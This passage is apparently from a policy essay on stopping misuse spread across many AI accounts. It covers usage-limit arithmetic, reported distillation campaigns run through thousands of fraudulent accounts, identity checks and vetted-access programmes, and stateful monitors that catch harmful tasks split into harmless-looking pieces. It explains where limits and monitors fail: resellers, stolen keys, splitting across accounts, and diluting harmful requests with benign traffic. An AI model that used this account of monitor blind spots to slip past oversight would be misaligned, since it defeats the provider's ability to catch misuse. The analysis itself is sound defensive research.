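As with Dan's spray paint, the number of accounts that someone needs for Q units of use, at a limit of L units each, is

N = ⌈Q/L⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If each account costs c to set up, in money or trouble, the limit adds about c × N to the cost of the job. (Strictly, it adds c × (N − 1), because they would need one account anyway.)

For a large job, the cost is about c/L per unit, so halving the limit has the same effect as doubling the price of an account. Bans also raise the cost. If the provider typically closes an account after u units, where u is less than L, the job takes about Q/u accounts instead of about Q/L.

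A limit deters people if the extra cost is more than the job is worth to them. That is most likely when Q is large, c is high and ordinary users can tolerate a small L.

A task that needs six answers fails the first of these conditions. Any limit that paying customers would accept is above six answers, so a user could finish the task with one account. Even under a limit of one answer per account, which would put the provider out of business, the user would need only six accounts. These would cost $30 in total if a fraudulent account cost $5, a figure chosen only for illustration.

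### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

Copying a model takes far more answers. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can also do it without permission. The harm depends mainly on how many answers a competitor collects, so a usage limit should have a better chance of stopping this kind of misuse.

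On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

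The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If Anthropic had capped every account at 500 for the whole campaign, the companies would have needed about 32,000 accounts, a third more than they had. At $5 each, the extra 8,000 would have cost $40,000, less than 1 per cent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek has publicly given as the cost of training one of its models. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

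A cap that reset every month would have been less effective. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but in two months the original 24,000 accounts could have collected 24 million exchanges without exceeding 500 each per month. A limit on request speed would have been even less effective. At 50 requests a minute each, 24,000 accounts could send 16 million requests in 13 minutes, while a single account would need 222 days.

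The companies also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Moonshot collected more than 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic described as hundreds of accounts, so each account averaged at least 3,400. With a cap of 500 exchanges per account, Moonshot would have needed at least 6,800 accounts, while DeepSeek, which collected only about 150,000 exchanges, would have needed about 300.

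Anthropic identified the campaigns largely from what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, which led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign, the largest at more than 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

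In a typical request from such campaigns, according to Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. An ordinary business might send the same request. The request became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

### Larger campaigns with fewer requests per account

In June 2026, Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gave enough detail about some of the campaigns to estimate how much each account was used.

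| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

Six requests a day is light use even for one person. Like the Tennessee ring with its 70 identity cards, Moonshot had so many accounts that it could use each one lightly. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as its own model's, and saving some of the exchanges for training. Much of the traffic was therefore real people's questions. To make Moonshot double its number of accounts, Anthropic would have had to cap each one at 28 requests in ten days.

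A cap would have hampered Alibaba more. At 500 exchanges per account per month, Alibaba would have needed about 100,000 accounts for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July, four times as many accounts as Anthropic had reported in June. At $5 each, they would have cost about $500,000, which a company of Alibaba's size could afford. Even if a cap had reduced the number of exchanges Alibaba collected, it might not have prevented the copying, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September report collected. Bans did not stop the campaign either. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

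SenseTime had a source that no account limit could restrict. It bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

### The replies to the accusations

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported on the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. The Chinese government first replied directly in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers also saw a lack of evidence.

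The American agencies published their advisory on 8 September. They named six companies, including StepFun, which was not among Anthropic's seven, and said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The next day, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

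The totals and examples Anthropic published don't let outsiders confirm who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it argues that the campaigns justify export controls on the advanced chips its Chinese competitors want. However, TechInformed notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their own models, including one of more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Calculating the effect of usage limits depends much more on how many accounts took part and how much they used, which Anthropic is well placed to count, than on which company ran them.

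Banks can rely on a law that makes structuring a crime in itself, but AI providers have less legal help. Opening accounts with stolen cards is illegal, but a former US export official told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API doesn't count as exporting it, so export controls don't apply. Lawyers cited by TechInformed think a provider probably holds no copyright in its model's answers. Providers are left with their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a customer who gave a false name.

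### Long automated campaigns

Some frauds and break-ins take thousands of requests, which puts them between the extremes of six answers and 16 million. They can stand out by their volume or speed, as the 2025 hackers did when they had Claude making several requests per second.

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to operate more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. They exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users, who thought they were talking to humans. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from Claude in two weeks, an average of roughly two per second. Under a limit of 10,000 messages per account every two weeks, which is generous for one person, the studio would have needed about 236 accounts, and it already had many disposable accounts.

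The volume was a reason to look more closely, but it didn't prove fraud. A lawful AI companion app could send just as many messages, and the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. An investigator would have to see how the studio advertised its apps to tell it apart from a lawful business.

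Heavy use of one account can also come from several people. One account that Anthropic investigated exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days because a reseller was using it to serve more than a dozen customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A volume threshold might well have flagged the reseller's account, but it would have missed that hour of work if the customer had used their own account.

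Stolen access is a different problem because the thief gets the victim's limit. For about three weeks, a hacker linked to an extortion group attacked other organisations using a stolen API key, the password that lets a company's software reach the model. The hacker didn't have to open an account, so c was only the cost of stealing the key, and L was whatever the key's owner was allowed. A fixed limit high enough for a busy company also lets a thief send many requests. The provider might do better to compare each account with its own past use, so that a small firm's key would trigger a warning if its traffic suddenly grew tenfold.

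### Heavy users with ordinary reasons

Suppose Miriam, an archivist, wants to transcribe 40,000 scanned pages of parish registers. She writes a program that sends Claude one page at a time with the same instructions. Under a limit of 500 requests a month, the job would take six years and eight months.

Her requests would also look suspicious by some of the standards Anthropic applies to distillation, because there are many of them, they are highly repetitive, and they all concern one narrow task. Unlike the copiers, she uses one account under her own name, so a low limit would restrict her much more than it restricted Moonshot.

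Many customers would have the same trouble with the limit. A company may serve thousands of people through one account, and a programmer's AI agent can use up 500 requests in an afternoon. Anthropic could exempt such customers, but copiers would then try to pose as them. In February it said fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

A provider can reduce the burden by making the threshold trigger an identity check. Anthropic can already require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. Miriam could show her passport once and carry on with her registers. A company with 5,000 fraudulent accounts would need 5,000 people who could pass the check, if each account used enough to trigger it.

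The provider could also give new accounts a low limit and raise it after a few weeks of normal use. Miriam would wait only once, whereas a copier would wait again with every account that replaced a banned one. The wait would be hardest on a new business whose app becomes popular in its first week, since its account would look much like the ones the American agencies advise providers to watch.

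## Identity checks and approved-user programmes

An identity check can confirm that a customer is a real person, has no other account, or has a legitimate purpose, but many checks confirm only one of these.

Suppose Tom wants 5,000 answers a month from a model that allows each account 500, so he opens ten accounts under invented names. The provider then starts to require photo identification. Tom's invented people can't pass, but he can show his own passport ten times unless the provider compares each new customer with those it has already checked. If it does, Tom is left with one account. He then asks nine friends to open accounts and send him their answers, and they pass both checks because each is a real person with only one account.

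If m people take part, each has k accounts, and each account has a limit of L answers, the group can collect

m × k × L

answers. A check for *uniqueness*, meaning that nobody has two accounts, reduces k to one but leaves m alone. With only one identity each, the eight pseudoephedrine buyers in Tennessee could still have collected 648 grams in nine months.

Requiring each account to belong to a different person still makes large jobs more expensive, because recruiting real people costs more than creating fake identities. At the illustrative price of $5 each, the 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's campaign would have cost $125,000. Paying 25,000 real people $100 each, also an illustrative figure, would have cost $2.5 million, and any of them might have revealed the campaign.

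If a task needs only six answers, limiting each person to one account helps only by keeping all the requests in one history, where a monitor could compare them.

Checking what users want the answers for could in principle stop Tom and all his friends. But a passport doesn't show what its owner plans to do, so the provider has to rely on indirect evidence such as a job or an employer, as European shops do when a professional orders a restricted chemical.

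### Checks on ordinary customers

OpenAI announced an identity check for organisations in April 2025. Singh reported in Business Standard that customers would need government identification to use some future models, and that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The rule slowed repeat verification more than it limited it, because the same document could still verify five organisations within a year.

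Under the stricter current rule, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. Verification requires a physical identity document from a supported country and may also require a selfie. OpenAI may also check a business's registration and tax records.

Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI wanted to tie each developer to one client organisation, which would make organisations easier to vet. Tying developers this way could be awkward for freelance programmers with several clients.

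OpenAI requires identity verification only for some products. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so Tom could continue using ten unverified accounts if the models available to them are good enough for his purpose.

According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may also ask customers for identification when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks on the service. The page sets no limit on how many accounts one person may verify.

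Anthropic's privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, allows it to collect identity documents, selfies and templates of facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A spokesperson said the requirement would apply to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations. SC World described the check as a way for these users to appeal.

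Such a check comes too late to stop someone who splits a harmful task carefully, because their requests may never look suspicious enough to flag. The July changes also apply only to consumer plans, not to the platform developers use to connect their software to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

### Programmes for security professionals

An *approved-user programme* gives wider AI access to people or organisations that the provider has vetted for a stated purpose. Such programmes suit cybersecurity because a company testing its own defences may need the same help as an attacker. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were defenders, and Claude couldn't check. Applicants to an approved-user programme have to make that claim to a reviewer, who can ask for proof.

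On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
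| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a physical identity document. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers, and can produce a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

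Requirements like these are harder to fake than a company number. Breivik's farming company was genuine, so a check of the business register would have found nothing wrong. A new front company for hackers would have to wait a year and find two certified testers who were dishonest or didn't ask questions.

Anthropic also restricts how members share what they obtain. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for client work, and clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. On the two higher tiers, only the team named in the application can have access. These rules reduce the number of people who could leak answers, but an approved employee can still send an answer to a friend.

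Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For its most capable models, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If someone spread the pieces of a task over three months and none were flagged, Anthropic could therefore delete the first pieces before the last were submitted. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the programme internally without any retention.

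OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added more levels for people who could show they were defenders. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. OpenAI forbids members to share or resell their access, and it keeps some safeguards in place even for approved users.

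OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much difference approval can make. In OpenAI's tests of requests involving advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with ordinary access and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

The test did not involve split tasks, but the gap suggests how approved-user programmes could help against them. If most of the legitimate users who ask for a piece of a split task are security professionals who can get approval, the provider can refuse everyone else while turning away fewer legitimate users.

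Vetting users works only for pieces of a task that mainly professionals ask for, because no provider will vet people before helping with everyday requests such as writing a cover letter.

### The restricted releases of June 2026

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government helped decide who could use some of the strongest AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality. A passport would have confirmed a customer's nationality, but most customers had presumably never shown Anthropic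 one.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited release at the government's request but did not want this to become the long-term default.

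A list of 20 known customers is a strong defence against outsiders splitting up misuse, because they can't open even one account. They would have to steal access or persuade someone at an approved organisation to help. But legitimate users who aren't on the list can't use the model either. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing the customers with "No law. No process. No oversight."

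The restrictions were also brief. Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, and OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anyone kept out in June had to wait only a few weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the lists prevented any misuse.

### Legal duties to identify customers

The main US proposals for compulsory identity checks would apply to cloud companies, which rent out computers, rather than to companies that answer requests with their own models. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers had been renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from.

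The proposal was not yet a final rule when the AGORA database collected its copy in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Representative Gottheimer (2026) proposed a bill with a similar aim, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*. It would give the department 180 days to issue rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers. The companies would also have to notify intelligence agencies if certain foreign entities were using their services.

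Congress has made more progress with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict remote use of controlled goods such as advanced chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

These measures could affect someone who rents computers to train a model or run an open-weight one, but they would do little about a person who sends six questions to Claude or ChatGPT. The June order did restrict access to models themselves. The government issued it as an export control, although a former export official had said that querying a model through an API isn't an export, so the legal position is uncertain.

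Another bill, the GUARD Act, would have much wider effects. It is meant to protect children, but every chatbot user would have to pass the same identity checks, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*. Even so, proof of age wouldn't stop splitting unless providers also checked for duplicate accounts, because an adult like Tom could prove his age on all ten of his.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For now, providers seem to make most decisions about whom to check, although Anthropic says its checks also help it meet legal obligations.

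### Mistakes, stolen access and borrowed identities

It is hard to say how often identity checks for AI fail. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse photocopies, scans and screenshots of identity documents, which makes simple forgeries harder, but they don't say in their guidance how many forgeries get through. Reliable prices for verified accounts are also hard to find.

OpenAI has admitted that a technical fault affected identity checks for individual members of Daybreak Blue. It withdrew access from the affected accounts, apologised, and told their owners to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks.

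A thief can avoid the identity check by stealing access from someone who has already passed. The hacker who used a stolen API key for about three weeks didn't need to prove anything to Anthropic. Defense Access requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a thief would have to steal a new one each week. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys.

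OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key. It first set the deadline for 1 September 2026, then moved it to 1 October for existing members. A thief who has copied a member's password still needs the key, and nobody can copy the secret stored on it.

These measures protect members from thieves but can't stop a member from using their access for someone else. A verified owner can plug in the security key, type another person's question and send back the answer. The resale market for cold medicine suggests that some people would do this for money. Access to a model that completes 95 per cent of advanced requests instead of 1.5 per cent could be worth much more to a criminal than cold medicine.

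### Objections to identity checks

One objection to identity checks is that the documents people submit may be stolen. Geudens (2026) argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks create collections of data that thieves can target. He cites the theft of personal data about some 1.2 million people from a server used by recycling centres in 82 Flemish municipalities. That case doesn't show how well identity-checking companies protect their files, but a breach could do lasting damage because a face is harder to change than a password.

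Anthropic responds by keeping the documents with Persona, a specialist company, rather than on its own systems. Anthropic can look at the records when needed, such as to consider an appeal, and says it doesn't train models on them. TechRadar reported that some users still worried that the companies would store their data and use it for other purposes.

People can also fail a check because they have the wrong document. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital and temporary paper identity cards, even government-issued ones. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained of being turned away after the identity company had accepted their document. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but OpenAI confirms that its staff can't override a result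 or give details of the decision.

Identity checks may also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist investigating her own government may not want any company to hold both her passport details and a record of her questions. Anthropic says it will share identity data when a valid legal process requires it. She might therefore not ask her questions, even if no official ever requests her data.

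Approved-user programmes also tend to favour established organisations. An individual researcher can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers or for Daybreak Red. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only through Daybreak Red, so a skilled independent researcher may have to use an older model than a large company's security team. Anthropic's separate requirements for small testing firms reduce this disadvantage but don't help someone who works alone.

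Both companies protect most people's privacy and convenience by applying the strictest checks only to sensitive capabilities. Anthropic's customers don't need approval to review their code or fix known flaws, and OpenAI's can keep using many products without showing identification. But someone who splits a harmful task into pieces can avoid the strictest checks if each piece needs only capabilities that anyone can use unchecked.

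### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

Cryptography offers a way to check for duplicate accounts without telling the AI provider who the customer is. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would check each person's documents once. The rest could work like this:

1. Tom's phone creates a long secret number, s.
2. The issuer signs the number without seeing it, and records that Tom has received his one credential.
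3. When Tom opens an account, his phone calculates a pseudonym p = H(s, provider), where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
4. The phone sends p with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that p comes from a number the issuer has signed but reveals neither the number nor the signature.

If Tom tries to open a second account with the same provider, his phone produces the same pseudonym, and the provider can refuse him. Another provider would get a different pseudonym, so the two companies couldn't match their records by comparing pseudonyms. The journalist could show that she had only one account without handing over her passport.

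The issuer must still ensure that nobody gets two credentials. If Tom says he has lost his phone, the issuer must cancel the old credential before signing a new number. Even then, the new number gives Tom a new pseudonym, so he could open a second account unless the provider closes the first. People without accepted documents would still have trouble unless the issuer had another way to recognise them.

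This kind of credential wouldn't show what Tom wants to do, and the privacy it gives him at different providers would also help him split a task between them. It also wouldn't stop his nine friends, who could each get a genuine credential and send him their answers as before.

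## Monitoring that considers requests together

Identity checks can't stop Tom's nine friends, but the content of their requests may reveal that they are working together. An ordinary monitor would probably miss this because it evaluates each request or conversation separately. A *stateful monitor* evaluates a request together with earlier ones, from one account or many.

### Reading one conversation from the beginning

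The simplest stateful monitor rereads a conversation whenever the user adds to it. If the requests are q₁, q₂, …, qₖ, the monitor judges

(q₁), then (q₁, q₂), then (q₁, q₂, q₃), and so on up to (q₁, q₂, …, qₖ).

Ruth wanted to know where a rival supermarket would open, so she asked her AI assistant separate questions about building permits, job advertisements and road widening. A filter that checks one question at a time finds nothing odd, but a cumulative monitor has all three by the end and may infer what she is trying to learn.

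In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on 4,634 harmful tasks, including jobs for AI agents, requests for images, and questions. Each task had a version split into harmless-looking pieces. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time on average. A small model with carefully written instructions defended successfully 93 per cent of the time by checking the requests cumulatively. It did better than o3-mini and the specialised filter Llama Guard 4, and cut costs by 90 per cent and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed many unrelated tasks into the conversations.

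GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well attackers could split tasks with today's models. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested newer monitors on part of the same data. They took 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and had a recent open-weight model, Gemma 4, play both the agent and its tools, so the monitors could read the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. They also made a second copy of each task with harmless requests mixed in.

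Each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10 per cent of the harmless conversations. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor too, using the best setting for each column.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged (%) | First flag at the right time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78 | 33 |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96 | 17 |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94 | 43 |
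| Passages that another step has picked out of the conversation | 93 | 50 |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped to identify harmful tasks. The results for timely flags, in the last column, are less encouraging. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the user's goal was completed. In one conversation, the agent decides at message 25 to send an email that will trick people into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 71 is too late to help the victims, and a flag at message 1 would stop a user who has done nothing wrong yet.

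Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Some were early only because the monitor flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. The researchers read 21 of the early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful. An earlier flag leaves less evidence to distinguish an attacker from an honest user who started the same way, though a provider might still prefer it to a late one.

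With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step and no harm occurred. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms. A provider looking for split misuse may mind them less, since a user who has just been refused may try to get the missing piece elsewhere.

### Keeping a list of what each user has obtained

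A monitor that reads one conversation at a time carries nothing over when the user opens a new one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack split up within a single conversation, with a modest rate of false alarms. The monitor caught only about 20 per cent of attacks when the attacker spread the work over separate accounts.

One way to connect a user's conversations is to list what the model has helped them to make. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that gives the model's answers in each conversation to another model, which checks them against a fixed list of capabilities. The result is a row of ones and zeros, v, with a one for each capability that the answers demonstrated. The detector then combines the rows:

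A = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

An entry in A is 1 if it is 1 in any conversation. Suppose a user gets a login page in one conversation and code for sending emails in another, which together could form a scam. With three capabilities on the list, the rows for the two conversations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the combined row is (1, 1, 0). Asking for the login page ten more times doesn't change the combined row.

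This method is better suited than a usage total to catching harm that comes from combining requests. But the detector has to know which conversations belong to the same person. It could also mistake an honest web developer for an attacker, since both may need login pages and email code. Because an entry never returns to zero, a developer who uses the model for a year could accumulate many ones. A simpler method, which *Magnet* uses for comparison, picks the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and has a model judge them together.

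### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't need to know who owns which account. It looks for similar requests wherever they come from, on the theory that the pieces of one attack have subtle features in common. For each new request, it works like this:

1. A small model reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
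2. Another program turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares the vector with the centre of each existing group of requests. The request joins the closest group, whose centre shifts slightly, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. Each group stores its suspicious requests, and the monitor adds up the highest scores among them.
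5. If the sum passes a set amount, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together. It then allows or refuses the new one.

The fourth step is another threshold, but it counts suspicion instead of tokens, and it counts by group instead of by account.

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider refuses any single request that scores 0.9 or more, and sends a group of requests for review when its five highest scores add up to 2.5 or more. Five accounts each ask about a different part of one company's network, and each request scores 0.55. None is refused on its own, but the scores add up to 2.75, so the second model reads all five. The real monitor also requires a minimum number of requests above a certain score, and its designers tuned the settings on separate data.

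Sorting requests into groups also keeps the monitor fast. Sorting a million past requests from scratch might mean comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. If the requests already form a thousand groups, a new request needs only a thousand comparisons. The second model is slower, but few requests reach it. For about 99 per cent of traffic, the delay was close to that of an ordinary monitor.

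To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid attacks in a large amount of harmless traffic taken from recordings of programming agents and web chats. An open-weight model divided difficult hacking exercises among stronger agents, and the monitor could read only what those agents received and did. One mix had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The researchers counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The *false block rate* is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

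| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (%) | False block rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0 | 4.30 |

At the same false block rate of 1.47 per cent, the stateful monitor caught about eleven more campaigns in every hundred. If a provider wanted to catch 85 per cent of campaigns, the stateful monitor would interrupt fewer than half as many harmless conversations. It also reacted sooner, after about 25 harmful steps by the researchers' measure of the slowest detections, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

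A third of the campaigns still got through at the lower false block rate. The monitor's advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, because the pieces of an attack become harder to detect. Real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, so a provider should expect worse results.

The test also used an unusually strict rule. To give the researchers something to measure, the monitor had to treat hacking exercises as forbidden, even though students and professionals solve them lawfully for practice. In their instructions to the second model, the researchers warned that this policy can block legitimate defensive work. The false block rate, which was 1.47 per cent for programmers and web users in general, could therefore be much higher for people who work in security.

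### False alarms when misuse is rare

A false block rate of 1.47 per cent sounds low, but in one million harmless conversations it produces

0.0147 × 1,000,000 = 14,700

false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many real campaigns the monitor finds along with them. If there are C campaigns per million harmless conversations and the monitor catches 65.8 per cent of them, the share of alarms that are true is

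0.658C / (0.658C + 14,700)

| Campaigns per million harmless conversations | Campaigns caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,580 | 14,700 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 658 | 14,700 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 7 | 14,700 | 0.04% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Its alarms become less reliable only because there are fewer campaigns to find, while the number of harmless users who set it off stays the same.

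The calculation counts one alarm per campaign, although a campaign may set off several. If each of 100 campaigns caused ten alarms, 4.3 per cent of the alarms would be true instead of 0.4 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the monitor works as well on a million conversations as it did on 27,200, which is optimistic.

Catching more campaigns does little to raise the share of alarms that are true. With 1,000 campaigns, the ordinary monitor catches 55 per cent of them and 3.6 per cent of its alarms are true, compared with 4.3 per cent for the stateful monitor. Even a monitor that caught every campaign would reach only 6.4 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With 100 campaigns, half of the stateful monitor's alarms would be true if it wrongly flagged only about one harmless conversation in 15,000, but it now flags about one in 68.

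Tests tend to hide this problem because researchers need to include enough attacks to measure anything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test set with pieces of 26 attacks scattered over about 1,100 conversations, roughly 1,000 of which contain no attack. About one conversation in eleven is therefore part of an attack, a far higher share than a real provider would expect. Pramod and colleagues avoid one common measure of accuracy because it depends on the proportion of test conversations that are harmful. They allow their monitors a false-alarm rate of up to 10 per cent, which would still mean up to 100,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

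The NPLEx log blocked a larger share of pharmacy purchases than this monitor would block of harmless conversations. But the blocked customers had tried to buy more than the law allowed, whatever their reasons, and they weren't accused of making methamphetamine. The programmer whose work resembles part of an attack hasn't exceeded any limit.

A provider can reduce the damage from false alarms by checking each alarm before acting on it. At five minutes each, reading 14,700 conversations would take 1,225 hours, or about 150 working days. If this check cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, then with 1,000 campaigns it would leave 592 true alarms and 147 false ones, so four out of five of the remaining alarms would be right.

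That improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who reads the same text as the monitor may well suspect the same honest programmer. Payment details, the age of the account or the customer's answer to a question would add new evidence. Banks check suspicious deposits in a similar way.

### What a provider can do with a flag

A provider's possible responses to a flag differ in what they reveal to an attacker and how much they hurt innocent users.

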